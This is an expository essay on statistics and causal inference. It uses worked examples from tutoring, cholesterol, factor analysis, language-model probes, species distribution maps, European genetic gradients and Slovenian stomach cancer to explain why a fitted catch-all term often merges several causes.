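# Can a Fitted Catch-All Term Be Read as a Single Mechanism?

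## How one fitted term absorbs many causes

Almost no study measures everything that affects its outcome, so many statistical models include a *catch-all term*, a fitted part of the model that absorbs the effects of causes the model does not specify. Ecologists fit a smooth surface to a map of sightings, psychologists use one number per person to account for a set of test scores, and economists fit a trend across years. Researchers commonly name the term and then treat it as one thing with effects of its own. That reading is sometimes right, but simple arithmetic explains why the term could look much the same if it had absorbed a dozen unrelated causes.

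Suppose a school wants to know how private tutoring affects exam marks, and has a record of each pupil's tutoring hours and marks. Help from parents also raises marks, but nobody recorded it. It is an *omitted cause*, something that affects the outcome and is missing from the model. Parents who help with homework also tend to pay for tutors, so their help is also a *confounder*, a cause of both the exposure under study (tutoring) and the outcome (marks). A noisy exam room is an omitted cause but not a confounder, because the noise does not affect who gets a tutor. The school may also speak of a pupil's "academic ability", which no test measures directly. Teachers infer it from the fact that pupils who do well in maths tend to do well in reading and science. A quantity that people infer from patterns in what they measured is a *latent variable*.

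### The omitted-variable formula

Let Y be a pupil's exam mark, X the weekly hours of tutoring, Z1 the amount of help at home and Z2 the pupil's exam anxiety. Suppose that marks really arise like this:

Y = X + 2·Z1 − Z2 + chance

An hour of tutoring is worth 1 mark, a unit of help is worth 2, and a unit of anxiety costs 1. Anxious pupils get more tutoring, and so do pupils with helpful parents: each extra hour goes with 0.5 more units of help and 0.6 more units of anxiety. In symbols, Z1 = 0.5X + r1 and Z2 = 0.6X + r2, where r1 and r2 are the parts of help and anxiety that have no linear relation to tutoring. The school measured neither, so it fits a straight line of marks on tutoring alone. Substitution shows what it will find:

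Y = X + 2(0.5X + r1) − (0.6X + r2) + chance

Y = (1 + 1 − 0.6)X + (2r1 − r2 + chance) = 1.4X + leftover

The leftover has no correlation with X, so least squares, the usual method of fitting such a line, returns a slope of 1.4. The true effect is 1. In general:

fitted slope = true effect + the sum, over all omitted causes, of (weight on Y) × (slope on X)

In *Linear Model and Extensions*, Ding (2024) proves the formula for any number of omitted variables. Statisticians call it Cochran's formula, and econometricians call it omitted-variable bias. Ding stresses that it is a fact of linear algebra about fitted coefficients and holds for any table of numbers, whether or not any of the variables cause each other. Any causal interpretation therefore has to come from outside the regression.

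The slope depends on who is in the data. In a town where the council hands out tutoring without regard to family, Z1 is unrelated to X and contributes nothing to the fitted slope, which becomes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Tutoring works equally well in both towns, yet one fitted slope is more than three times the other. The sign can also flip. If each hour of tutoring in that same town went with 1.2 units of anxiety, the slope would be −0.2 and tutoring would look harmful. Ding treats such reversals, where adding or dropping a variable changes the sign of a coefficient, as a form of Simpson's paradox.

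The formula also does not identify what was omitted. In the first town the two omitted causes together add 0.4 to the slope, and a single omitted cause with a weight of 0.8 and a slope of 0.5 would add the same amount. Omitted causes can also cancel. If anxiety had risen by a full unit per hour, the contributions would have been +1 and −1, and the school would have obtained the right answer despite two strong confounders. So an excess, or the absence of one, is compatible with any number of omitted causes. An analyst can still ask how strong an omitted variable would have to be to account for a result. Following Cinelli and Hazlett, Ding gives a version of the formula for this purpose. It measures strength by the share of otherwise unexplained variation that the omitted variable accounts for in the exposure and in the outcome, so the analyst does not need to know the variable's units.

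### One number for everything left out

Now let the school do better. It records many exams for each pupil, with tutoring hours that change from term to term, while help at home and anxiety stay roughly constant. It can then fit one extra number per pupil for whatever raises or lowers that pupil's marks apart from tutoring. Apart from a constant, this number estimates

U = 2·Z1 − Z2

and the equation for marks shrinks to Y = X + U + chance. For predicting marks, U is all that one needs. Anybody who knows a pupil's tutoring hours and U gains nothing by learning help and anxiety separately. The tutoring slope comes out right as well, because U now stands in for both confounders. (The leftover from the earlier straight-line fit would have been a poor substitute. It equals U − 0.4X plus chance, since the part of U that moves with tutoring had already gone into the slope.)

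It would be natural to call U "aptitude" and to start planning ways of raising it. But suppose the school also counts the homework that pupils hand in, W, and that homework depends on help at home alone: W = 3·Z1. Three programmes, each of which raises U by 2 with tutoring held fixed, then have these results:

| Change made | Change in U | Change in marks (Y) | Change in homework (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
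| Help at home up by 1 | +2 | +2 | +3 |
| Anxiety down by 2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Help up by 3, anxiety up by 4 | +2 | +2 | +9 |

For marks the route makes no difference. For homework the route is everything, and "the effect of aptitude on homework" has no single value.

*Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for a total that is a weighted sum of components. The total's effect on an outcome is the same however the total is changed if each component's effect on that outcome is proportional to its weight in the total. In U, the weights are 2 and −1. The effects on marks are also 2 and −1, so the ratio of effect to weight is 1 for both components and the condition holds. The effects on homework are 3 and 0, which gives ratios of 1.5 and 0, so the condition fails. The paper's everyday example is years of education as a cause of wages. Treating "years"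 as a single cause assumes that an extra year of kindergarten and an extra year of high school have the same effect on later pay, which few people would accept if it were spelled out.

Tsao and colleagues studied instrumental variables, a technique that estimates an exposure's effect using an instrument, something that shifts the exposure and affects the outcome only through it. A famous study used quarter of birth as the instrument for schooling. Tsao and colleagues simulated an exposure with two components, which the instrument moved equally. A unit of one component added 1 to the outcome, and a unit of the other added 2. The theoretical estimate was always 1.5, but the actual effect of raising the total exposure by one unit ranged from 0 to 4, depending on how much each component changed. A larger sample does not fix this mismatch, because the estimate converges on 1.5 whatever policy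 someone later adopts.

### Three claims, and the evidence for each

The example separates three things that people may mean when they name a catch-all term.

The *summary claim* is that the term gives the net contribution of the omitted causes, whatever they were. This is true of U for marks. The evidence for such a claim is mostly predictive. The model should do well on data not used to fit it, and adding a measurement of one omitted cause should shrink the term by about the right amount. The claim holds for one outcome and one population at a time. It also needs an argument that neither the term nor the measured variables have absorbed part of the other's contribution, as the tutoring slope did with part of U.

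The *common-cause claim* is that the term corresponds to one thing in the world that produces the observed pattern. Good prediction of the original outcome cannot establish this, since U predicts marks well even though it is two things. Evidence has to come from other outcomes. A single cause should affect marks, homework and attendance in fixed proportions, so the school could use a pupil's U to predict all three. There is a formal test of this one-factor reading, which is used in the case of life satisfaction and mortality. It would be better still to detect the supposed cause independently of the pattern it is meant to explain.

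The *intervention claim* is that changing the term has the same effects however the change is produced. Even a well-run experiment can't establish this if it changes the term in only one way. Testing the claim requires producing the change in at least two ways and comparing the effects per unit of change.

Neither the common-cause claim nor the intervention claim implies the other. For marks, U meets the intervention claim but fails the common-cause claim. A term might also track one real cause when every available way of changing that cause has side effects, in which case the common-cause claim is true and the intervention claim is false.

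### Ambiguous manipulation

Claims about how changing total cholesterol affects heart disease are the standard example of intervention claims that went wrong. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes experiments in which diets raised or lowered patients' total cholesterol. Some found that higher levels increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of the cholesterol carried in different particles, mainly low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), and the diets changed the two in different proportions.

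In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) define the manipulation of a variable as ambiguous when setting its value does not determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect. In their hypothetical example, total cholesterol is "medium" when exactly one of HDL and LDL is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, and 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. Setting total cholesterol to medium can produce either combination, and so either probability. Their other figures imply a rate of about 0.48 in the whole population, so the manipulation could lower or raise patients' risk. They also imply that an observational study would find a rate of about 0.61 among people with medium total cholesterol, which is not the rate that either manipulation would produce.

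Spirtes and Scheines consider how an analyst should answer someone who asks for the effect of setting the total to medium. The analyst could give the whole range of effects, average over prior beliefs about the components, or answer "can't tell". Giving a single number would be misleading, and they point out that a randomised trial would do this. Randomisation removes confounding but not ambiguity, and the trial's data would not reveal that the result depended on the particular drug or diet.

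They then change the numbers so that heart disease depends only on the total. At a medium total, its probability is 0.3 whichever component is high. The effect on heart disease is now determinate, but the effect on another illness in the example, which HDL alone causes, is still ambiguous. As with U in the case of marks and homework, the intervention claim can hold for one outcome and fail for another, so anyone who makes it has to name the outcome.

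The example simplifies the medicine. *Lipoprotein signatures of cholesteryl ester transfer protein and HMG-CoA reductase inhibition* notes growing genetic evidence that HDL cholesterol is unlikely to be a cause of coronary heart disease. The reasoning still holds, because raising total cholesterol through something harmless has a different result from raising it through LDL.

LDL cholesterol is an example of a variable with good evidence for an intervention claim. *Working towards full eradication of lipid-driven cardiovascular risk?* reports that in randomised trials with over 180,000 patients, each 1 mmol/l reduction was associated with a 19–23% lower cardiovascular risk. Genetic studies show that the route of lowering makes little difference, since inherited variants that disable three different drug targets bring comparable relative reductions in risk per unit of LDL cholesterol. Yet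 LDL cholesterol is still partly a summary, because the particles that carry it also carry a protein, apolipoprotein B, and differ in how much cholesterol they hold. *Concordance‐discordance between apolipoprotein B and lipid biomarkers* reports that in the Greek ATTICA cohort the two measures correlated strongly but often classified people differently, and that high apolipoprotein B was associated with more cardiovascular disease over 20 years, independently of LDL cholesterol.

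Modellers can handle ambiguity by restricting a claim to a list of ways of intervening, though the claim then covers nothing outside that list. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to state how they will carry out an intervention. Total cholesterol can then serve as a variable for somebody who only prescribes diets with comparable effects on LDL and HDL. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues that even the direction of causation can depend on the available actions. Suppose X1 influences Y1, Y2 influences X2, and two analysts work with the average of the Xs and the average of the Ys. An analyst who can change only X1 and Y1 will conclude that X drives Y, while one who can change only X2 and Y2 will conclude the reverse, even though both ran sound experiments.

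### Do latent variables exist?

A laboratory can measure the components of total cholesterol, but nobody has a list of components for a latent variable such as intelligence or extraversion, and the variable may not correspond to anything real.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), distinguish three views of what a latent variable is. A realist holds that it exists whether or not anyone measures it. A constructivist regards it as a product of the human mind. An operationalist holds that there is nothing beyond the calculated score, which is a numerical trick for simplifying observations. The paper defends realism, mainly because psychologists' own procedures presuppose it. A psychologist who concludes from test scores that John is more intelligent than Jane accepts that the conclusion may be mistaken, and measurement theory gives the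 probability of such a mistake. The conclusion can be mistaken only if there is a true order. A further objection to operationalism is that if the score is all there is, every set of questions defines its own variable, and it makes no sense to say that two different tests measure the same thing.

In a *reflective* model, the measurements depend on the latent variable. For example, people tend to agree with "I would make a good military leader" because they are dominant. In a *formative* model, the variable depends on the measurements. Socioeconomic status, for example, summarises income, education and neighbourhood, so it changes when a salary goes up. U is formative. Claiming that a variable is a common cause requires a reflective model and commits one to the variable being real, while a formative model is enough to claim that it is a summary. Borsboom (2006) objects on these grounds to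 reading principal components as causes. Analysts compute principal components as weighted sums of the measurements, so the components cannot have caused those measurements.

None of this shows that any given latent variable is real. Borsboom and colleagues argue that psychologists who use reflective models are committed to something real, but acknowledge that a good fit does not demonstrate it. They illustrate this with an old result by Wood, who found that when people toss coins and the tosses are scored as answers to test items, the data perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard model for measuring ability. They also concede that realism is only the natural interpretation of these procedures and that a constructivist might find another.

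The paper's second limit on causal claims is that a standard model of test scores, which compares people at one moment, can at most support the statement that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores. The model doesn't show whether intelligence has any effect within one person. Height has an effect both between and within people, since a tall person can reach the top shelf and a short person can reach it by putting on platform shoes, but nobody had shown the same for intelligence. Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within persons. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credited the argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. The wider dispute continues. *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024), a blog post defending latent variables, complains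 that a recent article by the personality psychologist William Revelle compares them to the Easter bunny.

### Why fit cannot choose the axes

When a model has several latent variables, a further freedom appears. In factor analysis each *factor* is a latent variable behind several measurements, and a *loading* is the strength with which a measurement reflects it. Write x for the list of measurements, f for the factors (uncorrelated, each with variance 1), L for the table of loadings and e for the independent errors, so that x = Lf + e. Let R be any rotation, which means that R multiplied by its transpose R′ gives the identity matrix. Then

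Lf = (LR)(R′f)

(LR)(LR)′ = LRR′L′ = LL′

In the first line, new loadings LR and new factors R′f reproduce the same measurements. In the second, the new loadings imply the same covariances between measurements as the old ones. Ordinary factor analysis measures fit by those covariances, so every rotation fits as well as the original.

In one factor solution for two verbal and two numerical tests, the verbal tests load 0.8 on a verbal factor and 0 on a numerical factor, and the numerical tests do the opposite. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes all four tests load about 0.57 on a factor that looks like general ability, and +0.57 or −0.57 on a second factor that contrasts words with numbers. Both solutions give a correlation of 0.64 between the two verbal tests (0.8 × 0.8, or 0.32 + 0.32) and 0 between a verbal and a numerical test (0.32 − 0.32 after rotation). One psychologist could report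 two separate talents and another could report general ability plus a leaning toward words or numbers, and the correlations would fit both accounts equally well. Analysts usually pick the rotation that makes the loadings easiest to interpret, which is a convention. Evidence for one set of axes has to come from experiments, outside variables, or features of the data beyond the covariances.

A single factor cannot be rotated, except by reversing its sign, but a different model may still fit the data equally well. Borsboom and colleagues give an example in which a model with one latent variable predicts the same covariances as a model with two. They also cite a proof that five continuous factors yield the same means and covariances as six distinct types of people. Means and covariances alone therefore cannot establish whether the "Big Five" personality traits are five continuous traits or six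 personality types.

### Directions and probes in neural networks

The same problems arise in the study of language models. When a network processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the text's *activation* at that layer. A *direction* is a weighted combination of these numbers that researchers treat as a single axis. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the text's position along that axis. A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict a label from the activations. Training on labeled examples finds the weights that best separate the labels, and researchers often name the resulting direction after the label.

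Training uses only activations and labels, so anything that correlates with the label in the training examples can end up in the weights. Suppose someone trains a probe on customer reviews to find a direction for praise. Restaurants are the subject of 90% of the praising reviews but only 10% of the complaints, most of which are about airlines. Suppose also that the network represents tone along an arrow *a* of length 1 and the restaurant topic along an arrow *b* of length 2, at right angles to *a*. The simplest probe subtracts the average activation for complaints from the average for praise. The averages differ by *a* and by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 of *b*, so the "praise direction" is *a* + 0.8*b*. The 0.8 corresponds to the slope on X in the omitted-variable formula.

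Ignoring noise, a review now scores 1 for being praise and 3.2 for being about a restaurant (0.8 times the squared length of *b*). Probes are commonly judged by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0 is perfectly reversed. This probe's AUROC is 0.99 on reviews like the training set, 0.75 where topic and tone are unrelated, and 0.19, far worse than guessing, where most praise is for airlines and most complaints are about restaurants. Other training methods choose the weights differently and may do better here, but they also use the topic whenever that reduces errors on the training examples, which it will if the signal for tone is faint or noisy.

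Experiments on the direction have the ambiguity that Spirtes and Scheines described. Researchers can add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network is writing and see how the text changes. Adding *a* + 0.8*b* changes both tone and topic, so either could make the text friendlier. Researchers usually guard against this by balancing the training examples, so that restaurants make up the same share of the praise as of the complaints. This brings the 0.8 down to zero, but balancing only works for the correlates that somebody thought to balance.

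## Fitted maps read as one process: species ranges and genetic gradients

Ecologists use species distribution models to explain where a species lives and how common it is there. A typical model relates counts of the species to measured conditions such as depth, temperature or soil. These conditions never explain the counts completely, and the errors are usually patchy: if the model predicts too few animals in one place, it tends to predict too few next door as well. Ecologists therefore often add a *spatial random effect*, a fitted value for each place, constrained so that nearby places get similar values. For counts, the model usually has this form:

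log(expected count) = baseline + effects of measured conditions + spatial effect

A spatial effect of 0.7 means about twice as many animals as the rest of the model predicts, since e^0.7 is about 2. An effect of −0.7 means about half as many. On a map, the values form a smooth surface with high and low areas.

The surface improves predictions for places that nobody sampled, provided they lie within the study area. It also reduces false positives. Neighbouring samples are partly repeats of each other, so a model that treats them as independent will be too confident that some measured condition matters. (The surface can also change the estimated effect of a measured cause, as it does with stomach cancer in Slovenia, the next case.)

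Many ecologists go further and interpret the surface itself. Paradinas, Illian and Smout (2023) list the usual readings in *Understanding spatial effects in species distribution models*. Some studies link the size of the patches to the species' home range, the area that an animal regularly uses. Others take the patches as a sign of dispersal, since young plants or animals tend to settle near their parents. Still others attribute the patches to one environmental driver missing from the model. Each reading can be reasonable. Suppose a species responds to only two conditions, one that varies across the whole region and one that varies over short distances. If the model includes one of them, the surface will look like the other. But real species respond to many more conditions than anyone measures.

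### A simulated species with known drivers

Paradinas and colleagues simulated a species so they would know exactly what each model left out. They generated three environmental drivers, which varied over small, medium and large distances, and then added specimens to the study area in rounds. The chance that a new specimen landed in a given place depended on the drivers and on how many specimens already lived nearby, which imitates a plant colonising new ground.

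They repeated this for fifty scenarios, took 100 random samples from each, and fitted eight models, one for each combination of the three drivers, from none to all. Every model also had a spatial surface. They fitted each model with geostatistics, which estimates how quickly the correlation between two places falls with distance, and again with a two-dimensional spline, a flexible sheet bent to follow the data. Both methods used default settings.

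They compared each surface with eight candidates: each driver alone, each sum of two drivers, the sum of all three, and dispersal. They gave each match a similarity-in-pattern score between 0 and 1. For every scenario they recorded how far each candidate's score fell below the best one, then averaged these gaps over the fifty scenarios. A candidate with an average gap of 0 was the best match every time, but not necessarily a close one, because the published gaps don't give the absolute level of similarity.

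| Drivers in the model | Drivers left out | Closest match, geostatistics (average gap) | Closest match, spline (average gap) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Small, medium, large | Sum of all three (0.01) | Sum of all three, tied with medium + large (0.04) |
| Small | Medium, large | Medium + large (0.01) | Medium + large (0.02) |
| Medium | Small, large | Small + large (0.04) | Large alone (0.03); small + large had 0.07 |
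| Large | Small, medium | Small + medium (0.04) | Medium alone (0.06); small + medium had 0.08 |
| Small, medium | Large | Large (0.07) | Large (0.00) |
| Small, large | Medium | Medium (0.08) | Medium (0.05) |
| Medium, large | Small | Small (0.06) | Small (0.09) |
| All three | None | Dispersal (0.09) | Large alone (0.14); dispersal had 0.34 |

With geostatistics, the fitted surface always most closely matched the sum of the drivers missing from the model, or the single driver when only one was missing. This supports the summary claim well, at least for a species with additive drivers. It counts against the common-cause claim, because the surface is equally smooth and easy to name whether it contains one driver or three.

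Dispersal was at work in every scenario. Yet in the models with no measured drivers, an ecologist who called the fitted surface dispersal would have picked the worst match of the eight candidates under both fitting methods. Dispersal was the best match only when a geostatistical model already included all three drivers. None of the summed candidates included dispersal, however, so the scores can't show how much of it the surfaces absorbed along with the missing drivers.

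The spline results are less tidy. When the small-scale driver was missing along with either the large-scale or the medium-scale one, the spline surface looked slightly more like the larger-scale driver alone than like the sum of the two. In both cases the small-scale driver had partly dropped out. Paradinas and colleagues suspect the default choice of knots, the points that determine how finely a spline can bend. A spline that bends too little cannot follow fine variation, which then ends up in the random error. The differences (0.04 and 0.02) are only suggestive because they are small compared with the spread between scenarios, and the spline did find the small-scale driver when it was the only one missing. But in the model with all three drivers, the geostatistical surface most resembled dispersal, while dispersal was the worst match for the spline surface.

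So the surface depends on the smoother and the sampling as well as on the species. Samples taken a kilometre apart cannot reveal a process that works over ten metres, and a study area one kilometre long is too small to show one that works over a hundred kilometres. Two ecologists with the same counts but different software defaults could each describe their own surface correctly and still name different "missing drivers".

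### Splitting the surface by scale

Paradinas and colleagues conclude that a biological reading of the surface is valid only if a single driver dominates what the model leaves unexplained, which they guess is "hardly ever" the case. As a partial remedy, they suggest splitting the surface into layers, from broad variation to fine, and looking for the process behind each one. This method assumes that one driver dominates at each scale.

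A row of eight plots shows what happens when that assumption fails. Suppose that moist soil favours a plant, that grazing animals prefer the moist end of the row, and that trees shade every other plot in a way that suits the plant. The entries are contributions to the log of the expected count:

| Plot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
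| Grazing | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Shade | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Surface (sum) | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Averaging each half of the row gives a broad layer of +1 on the left and −1 on the right. Subtracting it from the surface leaves a fine layer that alternates between +1 and −1. The fine layer is exactly the effect of shade, so the method works here, but the broad layer combines moisture and grazing. An ecologist who attributed the broad layer to moisture alone would get the shape of moisture's effect right but its strength wrong by half, and would not expect a fence against grazers to double the contrast between the two ends, as it would.

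A driver can also vary at several scales. Altitude differs between mountain ranges and between the top and bottom of one hill, so its effect would appear in more than one layer and might get a different name in each. The simulated species was a favourable case for splitting because each environmental driver had its own scale, but Paradinas and colleagues proposed the method without trying it on their simulations. Even in those simulations, dispersal would have been a fourth process, with no scale of its own, and the spline had already blurred some of the finest layer.

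Splitting is still useful for deciding what to measure next. If the broad layer looks like moisture, the ecologist can measure moisture and add it to the model. In the example, the broad layer would then change sign instead of disappearing, because only grazing would remain in it.

### Synthetic maps of European genes

Geneticists have drawn similar maps of human genes. In *Synthetic maps of human gene frequencies in Europeans*, Menozzi, Piazza and Cavalli-Sforza (1978) wanted to know how farming had spread into Europe from the Near East. Local hunter-gatherers might have learned to farm from their neighbours (*cultural diffusion*), or farming families might have moved, had many children and moved again, taking their genes with them (*demic diffusion*). Archaeologists could date the first farms but could not easily tell whether locals or migrants had worked them.

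Menozzi and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) to condense the frequencies of 38 alleles (variants of a gene) from ten places in the genome. PCA finds the weighted sum of the measurements that varies most between geographic locations, then the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each sum is a component, and plotting its values on a map gives a "synthetic map". The first component held close to 30% of the total information and formed a gradient from the south-east of the continent to the north-west. This gradient closely matched the route of early farming, and Menozzi and colleagues took it as support for demic diffusion. Cavalli-Sforza and his collaborators later made such maps for other continents, found more gradients and waves, and tended to attribute these to ancient expansions too.

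Anyone who reads a principal component as the trace of one migration is claiming a common cause, and needs to argue that other histories would have produced a different map. Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, showed that very ordinary histories produce the same kind of map.

### Why distance alone produces gradients and waves

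People mostly have children with someone from nearby, so genetic similarity tends to fall with distance even if no population ever marches anywhere. Three towns along a road are enough to show the consequence. Call them West, Middle and East. Suppose that allele frequencies have a variance of 1 in each town, and that their correlation is 0.8 between neighbouring towns and 0.64 between West and East. PCA first subtracts each allele's average over the three towns. The road looks the same from either end, so the two components that remain must be a contrast between West and East, and a contrast between Middle and the two ends. Their variances are

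West against East: 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

Middle against the ends: 1 − (4 × 0.8 − 0.64)/3 ≈ 0.15

The first component is therefore a gradient along the road, and it accounts for 71% of the variance, although movement in the example favoured neither east nor west. With other correlations, the gradient is still the first component whenever the end towns are less alike than neighbouring towns are.

With more towns the later components become waves. Each component is a pattern with a special property: replace every town's value by a weighted sum of all the towns' values, using their genetic covariances with that town as weights, and the result is the same pattern multiplied by a constant. If covariance depends only on distance, waves have this property. Take a wave cos(kx), where x is the position along the road and k sets how tightly the wave is packed. Two towns at distance d on either side of x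 have equal weight, and together their values come to

cos(k(x − d)) + cos(k(x + d)) = 2·cos(kd)·cos(kx)

This is the original wave times a constant that does not depend on x. Summing over all distances changes only the constant. The result is only approximate near the ends of the road, where some neighbours are missing. When covariance decays steadily with distance, long waves have the largest constants and so come first. Half a wave fitted to the road is a gradient, and a whole wave contrasts the centre with the two ends.

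Novembre and Stephens also show that, for a square grid of populations, the first two components are usually perpendicular gradients and the next two look like a saddle and a mound. These patterns are so general that JPEG compresses photographs with nearly the same set of waves.

They checked this by simulating a grid of populations that exchanged migrants at the same rate everywhere, with no expansion. The first component was a gradient in all ten independent runs. Its angle varied, but in four runs it ran from north-west to south-east, the same axis as in the European map. Real data show the same pattern. Greenish warblers live in a ring of populations around the Tibetan plateau, but the two ends of the ring do not interbreed where they meet in Siberia, so genetically the populations form a long strip. The first component tracked position along the strip and the second tracked distance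 from its centre, as the theory predicts.

As with the splines, smoothing may have produced some of the pattern in the genetic maps. The 1978 data had many gaps, so Menozzi and colleagues interpolated each allele's frequency onto a common grid before running PCA. Interpolation makes neighbouring points alike even if the people living there were not. *A Problem with Synthetic Maps* (Sokal, Oden and Thomson 2012, first published in 1999) showed that maps made from interpolated surfaces can display apparent trends even when the underlying data are spatially random.

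One response is to model the effect of distance and remove it. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) combines PCA with a spatial model to do this, and tests the method on simulated data with both local similarity and broad-scale variation. This resembles splitting an ecological surface by scale and has a similar limit, because broad variation that remains after the correction could still come from more than one migration.

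### What a real expansion would look like

The 2008 result shows that a gradient is weak evidence for an expansion, but it leaves open whether an expansion would produce a gradient in the expected direction. In *Principal Component Analysis under Population Genetic Models of Range Expansion and Admixture*, François, Currat and colleagues (2010) simulated farmers spreading from Anatolia across a Europe already inhabited by hunter-gatherers. In 19 of the 20 runs in which farmers replaced the hunter-gatherers entirely, the gradient in the first principal component ran from south-west to north-east, at right angles to the farmers' route. The same happened in 31 of 40 runs in which hunter-gatherers contributed 20% or 80% of the final ancestry.

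Their proposed explanation is *allele surfing*. A few families at the front of an expansion found each new settlement, so an allele that is rare elsewhere can become common at one point on the front by chance. Their descendants carry it forward, and it fills a wedge of territory that widens in the direction of travel. Another allele fills the wedge beside it. The largest genetic differences therefore lie across the route, between wedges, with little change along the route within each wedge.

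All ten runs of one scenario produced a south-east to north-west gradient like the one in the 1978 map. In that scenario, hunter-gatherers had earlier expanded from Spain, and farmers supplied only about a tenth of the final ancestry. Taken at face value, the map would then be evidence against a large migration of farmers. François and colleagues rightly declined to draw that conclusion. Different studies of living Europeans had found first components that ran east–west, north–south and north-west to south-east, and the choice of sampling sites affects the direction. The simulations also simplified European prehistory considerably. They are strong evidence only that the direction of the first component is a poor guide to the direction of a migration.

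In the simulations with interbreeding, the share of each population's ancestry that came from farmers usually fell along the path of the expansion, even while the gradient in the first component ran across that path. Geneticists could not measure that share in 1978 because they had no DNA from the farmers or the hunter-gatherers.

### What ancient DNA restored

DNA from ancient skeletons now lets researchers detect the supposed cause separately from the pattern in living people. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* (2024) reports a dividing zone from the Black Sea to the Baltic. West of it, farming arrived along with a large shift from local hunter-gatherer ancestry to ancestry related to Anatolian farmers. The new ancestry appeared in the Balkans around 8,700 years ago and in Denmark around 5,900 years ago.

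LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, estimated farmer ancestry in 618 individuals who lived between 8,500 and 5,000 years ago. Farmer ancestry fell by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 km from the origin of farming, though distance accounted for only 37% of the variation. They then simulated farmers and hunter-gatherers who moved, competed, had children and sometimes learned from each other. In the best-fitting simulation, roughly one farmer in a thousand converted a hunter-gatherer to farming each year. These conversions accounted for about 0.5% of the speed at which farming spread.

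Menozzi and colleagues were therefore right that farming reached most of Europe mainly through the movement of farmers, but their map was poor evidence for it because it could have looked the same without the migration. The gradient in living Europeans also reflects a later migration from the steppe north of the Black Sea, which brought in another large share of ancestry. Steppe ancestry is most common in northern Europe and farmer ancestry in the south, so one axis fitted to modern genes can easily combine the two.

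Even the gradient in farmer ancestry has more than one possible cause. In the simulations of LaPolice and colleagues, migration without learning or intermarriage replaced the hunter-gatherers completely and left no gradient. Some mixing must have produced it, but a little learning alone gives nearly the same slope as a little intermarriage alone. On their simplest map, the data fitted either a learning rate of 0.08% a year with no intermarriage, or no learning with about 1.6% of matings between the groups.

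It is also unsafe to infer from unchanged ancestry that no one migrated. Researchers have used a lack of new ancestry as evidence that a practice spread by learning, for example in the case of farming within the Near East. In the simulations, learning rates between 0.5% and 10% a year kept farmer ancestry from spreading across the continent, yet the movement of farmers still accounted for most of the expansion's speed. Hunter-gatherers who took up farming had children too, and their descendants filled the land ahead of the original farmers' families.

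## When the spatial term competes with a measured cause: stomach cancer in Slovenia

Ecologists often interpret the fitted surface, but epidemiologists more often add one as a precaution. They want to estimate the effect of a measured cause, such as poverty, and they include a spatial effect because neighbouring places are too alike to count as independent evidence. In a study of stomach cancer in Slovenia, adding the spatial effect almost erased the association the researchers set out to measure.

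Reich, Hodges and Zadnik reported the case in *Effects of Residual Smoothing on the Posterior of the Fixed Effects in Disease-Mapping Models* (2006), and Hodges and Reich returned to it in *Adding Spatially-Correlated Errors Can Mess Up the Fixed Effect You Love* (2010). Vesna Zadnik, a Slovenian epidemiologist, had stomach cancer counts for 1995 to 2001 and a socioeconomic score for each of the country's 194 municipalities. Mapping the data clearly showed that the west was generally richer and had less stomach cancer than expected, while the east was poorer and had more.

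Zadnik fitted the model below twice, first without the spatial effect and then with it:

log(expected count) = log(count at average rates) + baseline + β × score + spatial effect

The score has a standard deviation of 1, so β is the change in the log cancer rate per standard deviation of socioeconomic status. The spatial effect has a conditional autoregressive prior, which pulls each municipality's value towards its neighbours' average.

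| | Without spatial effect | With spatial effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of β | −0.14 | −0.02 |
| 95% interval | −0.17 to −0.10 | −0.10 to 0.06 |
| Cancer rate per standard deviation of score | 13% lower | 2% lower |
| Deviance information criterion (lower is better) | 1153 | 1082 |
| Effective number of parameters | 2 | 62 |

The deviance information criterion, which rewards close fit and penalises complexity, improved by 71 points even though the second model was far more complex. The wider interval was also unsurprising, but the researchers were puzzled that an association visible to the naked eye had disappeared. Statisticians now call this problem *spatial confounding*, though they disagree about what the phrase means and whether the problem exists.

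### Where the coefficient went

The change in β follows from simple algebra, which is exact when the outcome is a continuous measurement and approximate for counts. Let x be the score and y the outcome, both with their averages subtracted, and let g be the fitted spatial effect. Once the model has settled on g, the best β is the slope of what remains, y − g, on x:

new β = Σx(y − g) / Σx² = Σxy / Σx² − Σxg / Σx²

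The first term on the right is the old β, from the model without a spatial effect. The second is the slope that one would get by regressing the fitted spatial effect on the score. So

new β = old β − slope of the spatial effect on the covariate

The review *Spatial Confounding* (Pim, Prates and Carvalho, 2026) gives the same result for any number of covariates. For Slovenia the equation is −0.02 = −0.14 − (−0.12), so the fitted surface must fall by about 0.12 for each standard deviation increase in the score. The surface is high in the poor east and low in the rich west. The equation is the omitted-variable formula with the fitted surface in place of the omitted causes, and it likewise holds whatever the surface contains.

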